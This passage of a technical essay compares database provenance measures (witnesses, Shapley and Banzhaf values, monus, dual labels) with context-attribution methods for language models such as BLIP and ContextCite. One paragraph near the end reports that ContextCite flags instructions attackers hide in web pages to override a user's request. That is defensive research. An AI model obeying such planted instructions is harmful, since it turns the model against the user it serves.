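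Azúa and Bertossi also allow any probability distribution over selections in place of the coin tosses. If f, r and p are present with the probabilities used earlier, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their effects become 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18. The registry entry's effect is now 2.5 times that of the press report, although F is unchanged and symmetric in the two. Anyone who scores sources by randomly dropping them also chooses such a distribution, whether or not they report it.

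Livshits and colleagues concede that nobody has established which measure is right, though they favour the Shapley value for its theoretical backing. The choice may matter little in practice if one only wants to rank rows. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the Shapley and Banzhaf values tended to put rows in the same order.

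### What a list of scores leaves out

Consider a different computation, which returns Tromsø if it has f, or if it has both r and p. Perhaps f now states the answer outright, while r and p are two clues that give it away only in combination. Here are the scores for both computations:

| | *f and (r or p)* | *f or (r and p)* |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one item at a time | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Responsibility | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
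| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

The two computations give the same Shapley values and the same Banzhaf values, but deleting f removes the answer under only one of them. No one could tell from these scores alone what would happen if f turned out to be false. Responsibility distinguishes these two computations, but it does not distinguish *f or (r and p)* from a computation that needs any two of the three items, because it gives every item 1/2 in both cases.

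Deleting one item at a time takes the fewest runs, only n beyond the original, so people often use it. But r and p each get a score of zero, as would each of ten sources that all contained the same information. Such duplication is not unusual on the web, where outlets copy one another. Averaged scores avoid the zeros, but they don't show that r and p can substitute for each other or that neither can replace f. The minimal witnesses {f, r} and {f, p} show both facts, but they form a collection of sets rather than a ranked list.

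### When an added source removes the answer

Everything so far relies on monotonicity: adding source items never removes an output. Now add an item c. As a row, it is (Orrin Labs, Tromsø) in a new table called Departures, and as a sentence, it is "Orrin Labs has moved out of Tromsø." The query gets one more condition:

```
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM Departures d
    WHERE d.company = o.company
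      AND d.city = o.city)
```

Tromsø now appears exactly when *f and (r or p) and not c* holds. The set {f, r} is still sufficient on its own, but {f, r, c} is not. In a monotone computation, a sufficient set stays sufficient whatever else is present. Here {f, r} is sufficient only when c is absent, and a list of witnesses doesn't record this condition.

Monotonicity also makes minimal witnesses easy to find. The search starts with all the items and tests them one at a time, discarding an item if the computation still produces the answer without it. For the original query, the search keeps f, discards r and keeps p, which leaves {f, p} after three runs. The result is always minimal because the search keeps an item only if removing it loses the answer, and removing more items later can't bring the answer back.

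Without monotonicity, an answer lost by removing one item can return when more items are removed. Suppose there are two notices, one of an office exchange between Orrin Labs and a firm in Bergen in March, and one of a second exchange between them in June. A program that applies every exchange it finds will return "Tromsø" if it has both notices or neither, and "Bergen" if it has only one. Removing any single item from the set made up of f, r and the two notices loses the answer "Tromsø", so the procedure stops there, even though {f, r} would have been enough. Such a set is a one-removal-minimal witness, meaning that it fails when any single item is removed, though a much smaller subset might still succeed. One can't assume that a language model is monotone and has to test for it.

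Non-monotone queries also cause problems for the scores. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) points out that Shapley values can be negative for such queries. With f, r, p and c all present, Tromsø is absent, and the values are 1/4 for f, 1/12 each for r and p, and −5/12 for c. They add up to zero, as they should, and the minus sign shows that c keeps Tromsø out of the answer. The exchange notices are more troublesome. With f and r given, whichever notice is added first removes "Tromsø" and the other restores it, so each notice contributes −1 in half of the orders and +1 in the other half. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore both 0, although deleting it would change the answer.

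### How database theory handles negation

With the query text in hand, one would like a provenance expression that mentions c. Database theorists have several, and they disagree.

One approach adds a kind of subtraction, called monus and written ⊖, to the semiring of source labels. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, give the standard definition. Write a ≤ b if one can get b by adding something to a. Then x ⊖ y is the element that satisfies

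x ⊖ y ≤ z if and only if x ≤ y + z,

which makes it the smallest thing that, added to y, gives at least x. For whole numbers it is ordinary subtraction that stops at zero, so 5 ⊖ 2 = 3 and 2 ⊖ 5 = 0. For true and false, x ⊖ y means "x and not y".

Suppose one table holds the cities that the old query finds and another holds the cities that the company has left. Subtracting the second table from the first gives Tromsø the label (*fr + fp*) ⊖ *c*. This works for all 16 selections when the values are true and false, but it fails with polynomials. Monus (⊖) subtracts polynomials term by term, and *fr + fp* has no term *c* to reduce, so the result is still *fr + fp* and the correction is lost. One has to leave ⊖ unevaluated until somebody decides what the labels mean.

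Monus also breaks rules that hold for ordinary tables. One is that joining a table to the difference of two others gives the same result as joining it to each and then subtracting. Suppose a row labelled r + p is joined to a row labelled r in one table and p in the table to be subtracted. Subtracting first gives (r + p)(r ⊖ p) = (r + p)r = r² + rp. Joining first gives (r² + rp) ⊖ (rp + p²) = r². *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* (2025) reports that earlier researchers criticised monus for failures of this kind, though it relies on monus itself. Sen and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove which of the common semirings obey which rules, and found that published work had wrongly claimed that polynomials obey the rule above.

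*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) offers a rival account, in which a row keeps its whole label if it is absent from the subtracted table and otherwise gets 0. The two accounts treat duplicates differently. If every item is present once, *fr + fp* counts two copies of Tromsø and c counts one, so monus leaves one copy and the rival leaves none. SQL has both behaviours (EXCEPT ALL cancels copies one for one, and NOT EXISTS removes them all), so neither account is simply wrong. It can be easier to agree on whether a fact survives than on its label. For semirings in which two nonzero labels never multiply to zero, *Determination Provenance* (2026) proves that monus gives nonzero labels to the same facts as a simpler rule that counts a successful negation as 1 and a failed one as 0.

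Neither method treats the *absence* of c as something that contributed to the answer. Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, do, by giving each fact two labels: c for its presence and c̄ for its absence, with c·c̄ = 0 because a fact can't be both present and absent. They first rewrite the query so that "not" stands only in front of individual facts, and then multiply and add as before. The provenance of Tromsø becomes

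*frc̄ + fpc̄*.

The same method explains why Tromsø is missing. "Not (f and (r or p) and not c)" becomes *f̄ + r̄p̄ + c*, which means Tromsø is absent if f is absent, if r and p are both absent, or if c is present. When all four items are present, the barred labels are 0 and only c remains, so Tromsø is missing because c is present. The earlier accounts do not provide this explanation.

One can also leave the data unspecified and ask which databases would give a certain result. In an example with networks that have five uncertain links, Grädel and Tannen obtain a polynomial with 34 terms, one for each way of establishing that no point dominates the others. Setting labels to 0 picks out a particular network.

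The dual labels have their own drawbacks. Infinitely many facts are absent from any database, so someone has to choose which absences to label, and Grädel and Tannen give the untracked ones a 1. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) also notes that one cannot work out the provenance of "not φ" from the provenance of φ. If c and d are both absent, then "c is present" and "c and d are present" both have the value 0, but there is one way to refute the first and two ways to refute the second. According to *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026), plain lineage does not fit neatly into the dual-label construction.

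All of these methods require access to the query. One could learn from F alone that c blocks the answer, but not whether monus or NOT EXISTS describes how it does so.

### The cost of not knowing the query

Testing a black box on every selection of 40 sentences would take about 35,000 years at one second per run. Monotonicity makes it possible to find one minimal witness in few runs, but not to find all of them. For example, a monotone computation might succeed on every selection of more than 20 sentences and on just one selection of exactly 20, and fail on all others. Only a run on that one selection would reveal the exception, and there are about 138 billion selections of 20 to try.

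Actual causes are easier to find when the query is known. Meliou and colleagues prove that another SQL query can find all actual causes of a join query's answer, in time polynomial in the size of the database. For arbitrary logical formulas, deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete. Responsibility is harder to compute. If no table occurs twice in the query, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-hard, depending on the query's shape. The easy cases reduce to finding the fewest pipes that must be cut to stop a flow. In the example of Lind's company, each row is a pipe. Pipe f leads from Mara Lind to Orrin Labs, and r and p lead side by side from Orrin Labs to Tromsø. The responsibility of r depends on how many other pipes must be cut to stop the flow once r is closed, if f can't be cut. Only p must be cut, so the responsibility is 1/2. One hard case is a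 query that looks for triangles by joining three tables, each of which shares one column with each of the others.

Livshits and colleagues found an equally sharp division for Shapley values among queries that use no table twice. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute if the query is hierarchical. Otherwise, computing them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. A query is hierarchical if, for any two columns that it matches on but does not return, the tables that use one column include all the tables that use the other, or no table uses both. Every query over at most two tables is hierarchical, including the one about Lind. "Did any prize-winner found a company that went bankrupt?" is not hierarchical if prize-winners, founders and bankruptcies are in separate tables, because the founders table uses both person and company, while the prize-winners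 table uses only person and the bankruptcies table uses only company.

The same dividing line was already known from databases in which each row is present only with some probability. *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering* (Deutch, Frost and colleagues, 2021) partly explains the coincidence by proving that, for every yes-or-no query, an efficient way to compute its probability yields an efficient way to compute Shapley values. Let Nₖ be the number of selections of k of the n items that produce the answer. If each item is present with probability q, the probability of the answer is Σ Nₖ qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which for f, r and p is 2q²(1 − q) + q³. Calculating this for n + 1 different values of q gives enough equations to solve for all the Nₖ. An item's Shapley value depends only on such counts, taken once with the item always present and once with it deleted. When Bertossi and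 colleagues surveyed the field, it was still an open problem whether an efficient way to compute Shapley values also yields an efficient way to compute probabilities.

The worst case for computing Shapley values may not be typical. Deutch and colleagues took queries from two standard benchmarks and, starting from each answer's provenance expression, computed exact Shapley values within 2.5 seconds for 98.67% of the answers in one benchmark and 83.83% in the other. For the rest, they ranked the rows with a quick approximation. Abramovich and colleagues later developed a method that was up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones, and extended the calculation to sums, counts and other aggregates. Part of the speedup comes from the fact that a row's Banzhaf value equals the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to that row's probability, when every probability is 1/2. For example,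 the probability of Tromsø is *f(r + p − rp)*, where the letters now stand for probabilities. Its derivative with respect to *f* is *r + p − rp*, which is 3/4 when every probability is 1/2, and this is the Banzhaf value of *f*. One pass of the algorithm that computes these derivatives therefore scores every row.

These faster methods all start from the provenance expression, so they cannot be used on a black box. Shapley values can still be estimated by sampling, which draws random orders of the items, adds the items in each order up to and including i, and records how often i completes the answer. For a monotone computation, about 740 orders are enough to estimate a Shapley value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of items. Each order requires two runs per item scored. But if 40 press reports contain the same information and any one would suffice, each has a Shapley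 value of 1/40, or 0.025, and an error of 0.05 makes them indistinguishable from irrelevant text. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 18,000 orders.

For unions of join queries, a nonzero score cannot be extremely small, so a reasonable amount of sampling can estimate it to within a chosen percentage of its true value. This guarantee does not hold in general for queries with negation. Bertossi and colleagues describe a result by Reshef and co-workers, who found a join query with negated conditions whose scores no efficient method can estimate this accurately, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

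## Which parts of the context produced an answer

To check a model's answer, one short selection of the document's sentences that produces the same answer is enough, and the model's output on all 2ⁿ selections is unnecessary. For the journalists with the 35-page police file, a short selection from which the model still names the same officer would be enough. BLIP, a system built by Lin and colleagues, finds such selections. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead gives every sentence a score. Checking a selection takes one run of the model, whereas checking a list of scores takes many.

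### A witness made of sentences

Lin and colleagues define a "verifiable provenance" as a selection of a text's sentences, kept in their original order, that gives the same answer as the full text. This is a witness whose source items are sentences. If the model behaves like the query about Lind's company, {f, r} is a verifiable provenance.

When two answers are not identical, researchers usually use another language model to check whether the answers mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues tested five models on this task with 2,000 labelled pairs of texts, and the models were right about 94% of the time.

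Asking the model which sentences it used would take less computation. Lin and colleagues numbered the sentences, asked three models for the numbers behind an answer, and then repeated the question with only those sentences as context. GPT-4o mini gave its original answer again in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. These are older models, and current ones may do better. A model can also fail this test by leaving out one necessary sentence, even if every sentence it named was relevant. Picking sentences by their similarity to the question was no more reliable. Even when the selection covered 10% of the text, the success rate ranged from 49% to 78% across five collections of documents.

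### Prune, then refine

The one-at-a-time search from the previous section is slow with a language model. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP avoids most of this time and cost by discarding large pieces of text first.

In the pruning phase, BLIP cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It can then work upwards, running the model on the best block, then the best two, and so on until the model gives the original answer again. If that takes k blocks, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 blocks in total. BLIP can also work downwards, using a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked blocks that suffices, which means reading between 19 and 67 blocks. Working upwards therefore requires less reading if k is five or less, and working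 downwards requires less if k is twelve or more. Because k is unknown beforehand, BLIP starts upwards and switches to the binary search after about eight blocks.

The refinement phase removes single sentences from what is left. For longer selections it uses a faster variant. After each success, this variant doubles the number of sentences it tries to remove next (one, then two, then four), and after a failure it goes back to one. Both variants start at the end of the text so that successive prompts share the same opening. Model providers charged a half or a quarter of the usual price for an opening they had already processed. BLIP repeats the pass until no further removal succeeds.

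Lin and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from each of the five collections, using GPT-4o mini:

| Collection | Average length in tokens | Size of the witness | Cost relative to the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Qasper) | 8,972 | 3.3% of the text | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia pages (Natural Questions) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 |
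| Contracts (CUAD) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 |

The search took between 4 and 10 seconds. Every selection reproduced the answer because BLIP only returns selections that it has already tested, so its achievement lies in the sizes and costs.

Two other sets of questions about tables list the rows behind each answer, so they test whether a black-box search can recover database provenance. BLIP returned exactly the listed rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, compared with 58% to 83% for models asked to name the rows. The query about Lind would be a harder test, because its lineage contains both r and p while a minimal witness contains only one of them.

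BLIP can also look for several witnesses by repeatedly splitting the text in half and continuing with the halves that still give the answer. Searching for up to five witnesses raised the cost ratio from about 1.3 to 1.8. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this search can miss alternatives. For example, suppose each of the three sentences about Lind is its own block, in the order f, r, p. The first split puts f and r in one half and p in the other. The search finds {f, r} in the first half and nothing in the second, but it never tries the alternative {f, p} because f and p are in different halves.

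### Whether more text keeps the answer

Lin and colleagues use "minimal provenance" to mean a one-removal-minimal witness, which no longer produces the answer if any single sentence is removed. Their "strictly minimal" provenance is a minimal witness in the database sense, which contains no smaller witness. BLIP guarantees only one-removal minimality. The two kinds of minimality coincide for a monotone computation, so it matters how close language models are to being monotone.

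Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if adding sentences to a witness always gives another witness. They tested this by taking one minimal provenance per question, sampling 100 larger selections that contained it, and counting how many still gave the answer. The average was 90.7% for GPT-4o mini, 94.0% for GPT-4o and 88.0% for Gemini 2 Flash. These averages are more safely read as showing that adding text to a sufficient selection lost the answer about one time in ten, although the paper presents them as the percentage of strongly monotonic tasks. If every question failed on 10 of its 100 selections, the average would be 90% with no strongly monotonic tasks.

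They also define a weaker property, weak monotonicity. A task has it if, starting from any witness, one can add the remaining sentences one at a time, in some order, so that every set along the way is also a witness. They tested for such a path from only one minimal provenance per question, although the definition requires one from every witness. Between 96.7% and 98.7% of tasks passed, depending on the model.

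According to their Theorem 1, every minimal provenance of a weakly monotonic task is strictly minimal. With the definitions as published, this is false. Take a text of four sentences, T = {a, b, c, d}, whose witnesses are

{a}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c} and T.

The task is weakly monotonic because every witness has a path of witnesses up to T. The path from {a} runs through {a, d} and {a, b, d}, so it covers those two witnesses as well, and {a, b, c} is one step from T. Removing any one sentence from {a, b, c} leaves {b, c}, {a, c} or {a, b}, none of which is a witness, so {a, b, c} is minimal in the sense of Lin and colleagues even though it contains the witness {a}. Their proof uses a path from the smaller witness up to the larger one, but the definition only provides a path up to T, and that path may not pass through {a, b, c}.

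Starting from the full text, BLIP's one-at-a-time refinement would remove d and then get stuck at {a, b, c}. The doubling variant would find {a}, but only because it happens to try removing b and c together.

The theorem does hold for strongly monotonic tasks because, as with a monotone query, removing more sentences can never bring back a lost answer. How often BLIP returns more than it needs to on real documents is an empirical question. Its near-perfect recovery of the listed rows suggests that this is rare for questions about tables. It may be more common in ordinary prose, which contains corrections and qualifications.

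### Answers that vary from run to run

The definition of a witness assumes that the same input always gives the same answer, but language models normally draw their tokens at random. Setting a parameter called the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but near-ties and rounding errors still cause some variation. Lin and colleagues ran 500 question-and-text pairs 50 times each at this setting. Depending on the model and the collection, the most common wording accounted for 93% to 99% of the runs on average, and the most common meaning for 97% to 99.8%.

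Small error rates add up over a search. If each run had an independent 1% chance of an odd answer, a search of 100 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one. That is probably too pessimistic, since the variation is likely concentrated in a few questions where two answers are almost equally probable. In those cases, though, one odd answer can make the search keep a sentence it could have dropped, or drop one it needed. To guard against this, BLIP treats answers as tied if their probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, and accepts a selection if any of its top answers matches any top answer on the full text.

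At ordinary temperatures, a witness could be defined as a selection that gives the answer in most runs. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of majority vote with three commercial models at temperature 1.0. The results hardly changed between one sample and ten, but the questions asked for short factual answers, and longer ones would presumably vary more. Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since a selection that gives "Tromsø" in 55% of runs would be a witness but one that gives it in 45% would not.

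### Scores from a fitted model

ContextCite avoids the threshold because it works with the probability of the original response. Its steps are:

1. Draw random selections of the sentences, keeping or dropping each with equal chance.
2. For each selection, calculate the probability p that the model would generate its original response.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
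4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number by adding up a constant and one weight for each sentence present.

ContextCite uses the weights as the scores. It fits them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. To score a single statement within a longer response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the part of the response that precedes it.

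Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences to see how far the response's probability fell, and by testing whether the scores correctly ranked random selections of sentences by how probable each made the response. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024, on news summaries, multi-step questions and questions about Wikipedia articles. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time, measuring each sentence's similarity to the response, and adding up the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. The attention method came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi.

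So a linear model is often a good approximation. It is a poor one for f, r and p. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight selections gives

−1/4 + (3/4)f + (1/4)r + (1/4)p,

where each letter is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients are the Banzhaf values from the previous section, as they always are in a fit that gives every selection equal weight. The predictions look like this:

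| Selection | "Tromsø" appears | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | −1/4 |
| {f} | 0 | 1/2 |
| {r} or {p} | 0 | 0 |
| {r, p} | 0 | 1/4 |
| {f, r} or {f, p} | 1 | 3/4 |
| {f, r, p} | 1 | 1 |

The fit's largest error is for {f}, where it predicts 1/2 even though f contains no city. ContextCite's logarithms do not correct this. If the probability of "Tromsø" is 0.99 when the sentences suffice and 0.01 when they don't, the fit on the converted scale still predicts a probability of 1/2 for {f}. LASSO does not correct it either, because as the penalty grows, the weights of r and p reach zero before the weight of f does. A user could therefore be given f as the only source for a city that f does not mention.

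The fit for *f or (r and p)*, which has the same Banzhaf values, differs only in the constant, which is 0.

One remedy is to include interactions in the fitted model. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang (2026) replaces linear models, which miss cases where items help or block one another, with models that can represent pairwise effects. Zhang tested them on training tasks and on worked examples placed in a prompt, where they led to a 40% improvement in choosing examples. With a term for each pair, the error for f, r and p is 1/8 on every selection, down from as much as 1/2. This requires many more terms, since 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs.

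Another line of work estimates only the effects of single deletions, rather than arbitrary selections, using less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) treats each token's presence as a continuous value between fully on and fully off, and lowers it by gradually masking attention to the token. The effect of lowering one token's value can be written as a series. Its first term is the ordinary gradient, which one backward pass gives for all tokens at once. Computing the later terms exactly would take far too long, so the method estimates them by following the gradient in random directions. It then directly evaluates the few tokens with the largest potential errors.

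The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires the later terms to shrink quickly. If it holds, with high probability all n estimates are accurate to within about ε after a number of evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε. That number does not depend on the length of the context, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method of the same general kind can do substantially better. In their experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, the model's behaviour was consistent with stability. The method needs access to the model's internals. It also shares the weakness of all one-at-a-time deletion, so even a perfect estimate for r or p would show no effect.

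*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model of 181 million parameters to stand in for a large model that users can reach only through an interface. Its targets include GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public.

Attribution is more complicated in conversations with AI agents, because the model itself wrote much of the context. Suppose an agent looks up Lind's company in a registry, notes "Orrin Labs is in Tromsø", and ten messages later books a flight there. A single round of scoring may credit the note and miss the registry entry behind it. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution recursively, first to the final statement and then to each earlier passage that it depended on. Cui and Widom trace a database row in the same way. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, recursive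 attribution raised the share of original sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. The exact spans of text were harder to recover. The score for those, on a measure that combines missed and false matches, rose from 8.7 to 40.3 out of 100.

ContextCite's scores can also help detect instructions that attackers hide in web pages to override the user's request. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case for a linear model, since one passage is enough to change the response.

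### Shapley shares for retrieved documents

Exact Shapley values average each document's contribution over all orders in which the documents could be added. Calculating them requires running the model on every combination of documents, which is feasible only when the search step retrieves a few. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates these values for every pair of a document and an output token. One step of its method assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

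*TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by looking up the most similar known examples, because its exact Shapley values can be calculated in polynomial time. The values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, and how well they describe the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

*MaxShapley* (2025) is designed to pay the websites behind AI search answers. It breaks the answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by adding up the best rating for each point. Shapley values are easy to calculate for this sum. Suppose the key points are "Lind founded Orrin Labs" and "Orrin Labs is based in Tromsø", with equal weight and full support from the relevant sentences. Then f gets 1/2 and r and p get 1/4 each, whereas the Shapley values for producing "Tromsø" were 2/3, 1/6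 and 1/6. The shares differ because MaxShapley gives f credit for its own key point even when no other sentence is present.

A larger difference is that MaxShapley never removes a source to see how the model's output changes. A website could therefore earn a share of the payment for supporting an answer that the model took entirely from elsewhere. This may be defensible as a payment rule, but it does not identify which sources the model used.

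### Removing, keeping and reordering documents

One can also report which changes to the context would change the answer, instead of dividing credit. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for the smallest set of documents whose removal changes the answer, and for the smallest set that produces the answer when added to an empty context. For Lind's company, the smallest removal is {f}, and the smallest additions are {f, r} and {f, p}. The tool tries smaller sets first and, among sets of the same size, starts with those whose documents seem most relevant.

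RAGE also changes the order of the documents, whereas the rows of a relational table have no order. In one demonstration, a user asks Llama 2 which of Djokovic, Federer and Nadal is the best tennis player. The model answers "Federer", apparently because of a document that ranks players by matches won. Moving that document from first to second place changes the answer to "Djokovic". A witness for a language model is therefore a sequence rather than a set, and a complete account of what produced "Federer" would have to include the document's position.

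A list of individual changes can become long, and each change covers only one alternative context. Rorseth and colleagues (2025) look for rules that cover many contexts at once. A retention rule says that the output meets some condition whenever a given set of sources is present, whatever else is in the context. An omission rule says that the output meets the condition whenever all the sources in the set are absent. If the model follows the query, the smallest retention rules for the answer "Tromsø" are "keep f and r" and "keep f and p". The smallest omission rules for an answer other than "Tromsø" are "drop f" and "drop r and p".

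A retention rule is stronger than a witness because its sources must remain sufficient in every larger context. The search therefore starts with the full set and works down, and it can skip every smaller set inside one that fails. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, and the search needed about 500 runs to find all the retention rules, 250 for the omission rules and 750 for both. With more than about ten sources, the search becomes impractical unless one groups them.

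A retention rule must hold in every larger context, which causes trouble with sentence c, "Orrin Labs has moved out of Tromsø." Once c is among the possible sources, "Tromsø" has no retention rule, because any set of sources can be enlarged to include c, which contradicts that answer. It has no omission rule either, because the empty context would also have to give the answer. This case needs a mixed rule, "keep f and r, and drop c", which neither type can express.

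Rorseth and colleagues tested their rules on 50 HotpotQA questions, each with two necessary documents and three distractors, using GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The method found nearly all the expected retention rules, along with many unexpected ones. Models often gave the right answer when a supposedly necessary document was missing. Some distractors were informative. For example, a model could work out that the Beastie Boys formed before The Shins without the document on the Beastie Boys' founding if another document mentioned a song they released before 1996, the year The Shins formed. In other cases the models ignored an instruction to reply "N/A" and guessed, perhaps because their training data had included the same Wikipedia pages.

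### When the model needs no passage

Suppose a model is given an encyclopedia article about Norway and asked for the country's capital. Almost any current model will answer "Oslo" with or without the article. The empty selection is then a witness, and it is the only minimal one because every other selection contains it. If the model is also monotone, deleting sentences never changes the answer, so no sentence is an actual cause and all the Shapley values are zero.

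Running the model without context takes little compute and would be a sensible first step in any attribution. Rorseth and colleagues never tested this case in their experiments, because the software returned "N/A" for an empty context without calling the model. BLIP's refinement step, as written, could remove the last remaining sentence, but Lin and colleagues do not discuss what an empty result would mean. It would not necessarily mean that the model knew the answer. In their collection of contracts, 71% of the questions call for a yes or a no, and a model given no context may well answer "no" by default.

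When a model gives the same answer without any context, no passage was needed, and in that run the answer came from its weights. The original answer may have come from the weights too, or the model may have read "Oslo" in the article and used its weights only once the article was removed. Deletion tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because the output is the same either way.

Researchers can try to tell whether an answer came from the context or from training by looking inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it writes. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) trained probes on prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, so that the answer revealed which source the model had used. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*,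 object that this confuses where an answer comes from with how the model resolves a conflict.

Their alternative ensures that only one source is available. They took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether a model could already supply a particular name from each one. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to rely on memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes reached up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text reached about 0.66. The wording of the passages therefore reveals something about the source, but far too little to explain the probes' scores. On the earlier benchmark with contradictory prompts, the new probes scored between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.64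 to 0.76 for the old ones.

Brink and colleagues then applied a probe to questions that a model could answer from either source. It classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. If that is right, an empty witness is often a poor guide to which source the model used in the original run, because models that can answer without the context still tend to use it. However, the probe was trained only on examples with one available source, and there is no independent record of which source a model used when both were available.

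The probe had mixed results on other checks. When the researchers paired known facts with irrelevant passages, it attributed 92% of the answers to the model's memory, so it does not simply detect that some context is present. But when an unrelated passage contained the answer word for word, the probe's score fell to 0.724, and that of a more complex probe fell to 0.541, close to chance. Each model also needs its own probe, and using one requires access to the model's hidden states.

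### Enough for the model, not for the reader

BLIP searches for a small witness, so if a model answers "Tromsø" when it has only r, BLIP can discard f as unnecessary and return r alone. A journalist who read only r would learn where Orrin Labs is based, but would miss the sentence they most needed, f, which connects Orrin Labs to Mara Lind.

Lin and colleagues recognise this gap and call a selection a "true provenance" if it would lead a person to the same answer. They asked eight people to judge selections from a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave BLIP's selections an average of 4.75 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity search. They thought BLIP had included the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search. The sample is small, but the complaints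 are informative. One selection listed a man as the "involved officer: reporting officer", which was enough for the model to name him but left a participant unsure whether he had used force. BLIP also included text that participants didn't need. It kept an earlier mention of Amazon because the model needed it to interpret "we employed 29,239 people", but the participants already knew which company they were reading about.

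A selection can also reproduce an answer by coincidence. A model asked when a scientific paper appeared may give the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper. BLIP searches for several witnesses partly for this reason, so that a person can reject a coincidental one and look at the next. The problem is worse for questions that combine many values. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a single row containing 3 is a minimal witness for the average but doesn't explain it. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for questions that resemble positive relational queries, and for simple counts and sums.

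If the parts of the context that most influenced a model's answer would not convince a person, the answer may be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sentences that ContextCite had scored highest for one of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's replies distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones considerably better than when it had the whole context.

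## Sources that support an output and sources the model used

The sentences that lead a model to an answer do not always support it, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues could use influence to spot wrong answers. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which links a statement to a source that supports it, from contributive attribution, which links a statement to a source that helped to cause it.

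To test whether a source supports a statement, one checks whether the source contains the same words, makes the same claim in other words, or implies the claim. This check does not involve the model, so if two models give the same answer, the same sources support both.

The test for contribution does involve the model. Worledge and colleagues, who define contribution only for training data, compare the model with a second one trained without the source in question. One version of the test measures how much the probability of the original answer changes, and another checks whether the answer's meaning changes. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Under the second version, a document contributed if the model trained without it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original. Because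 the test removes one source at a time, neither r nor p would count as having contributed to "Tromsø" if both were training documents.

In a database, the distinction between sources that support an output and sources used to produce it hardly matters. The query about Lind's company specifies exactly which rows put a city in the result, so the witness {f, r} both justifies the answer "Tromsø" and is enough to make the query return it. A language model has no such explicit conditions for its outputs, and a source can support an output without having led the model to produce it, or the reverse.

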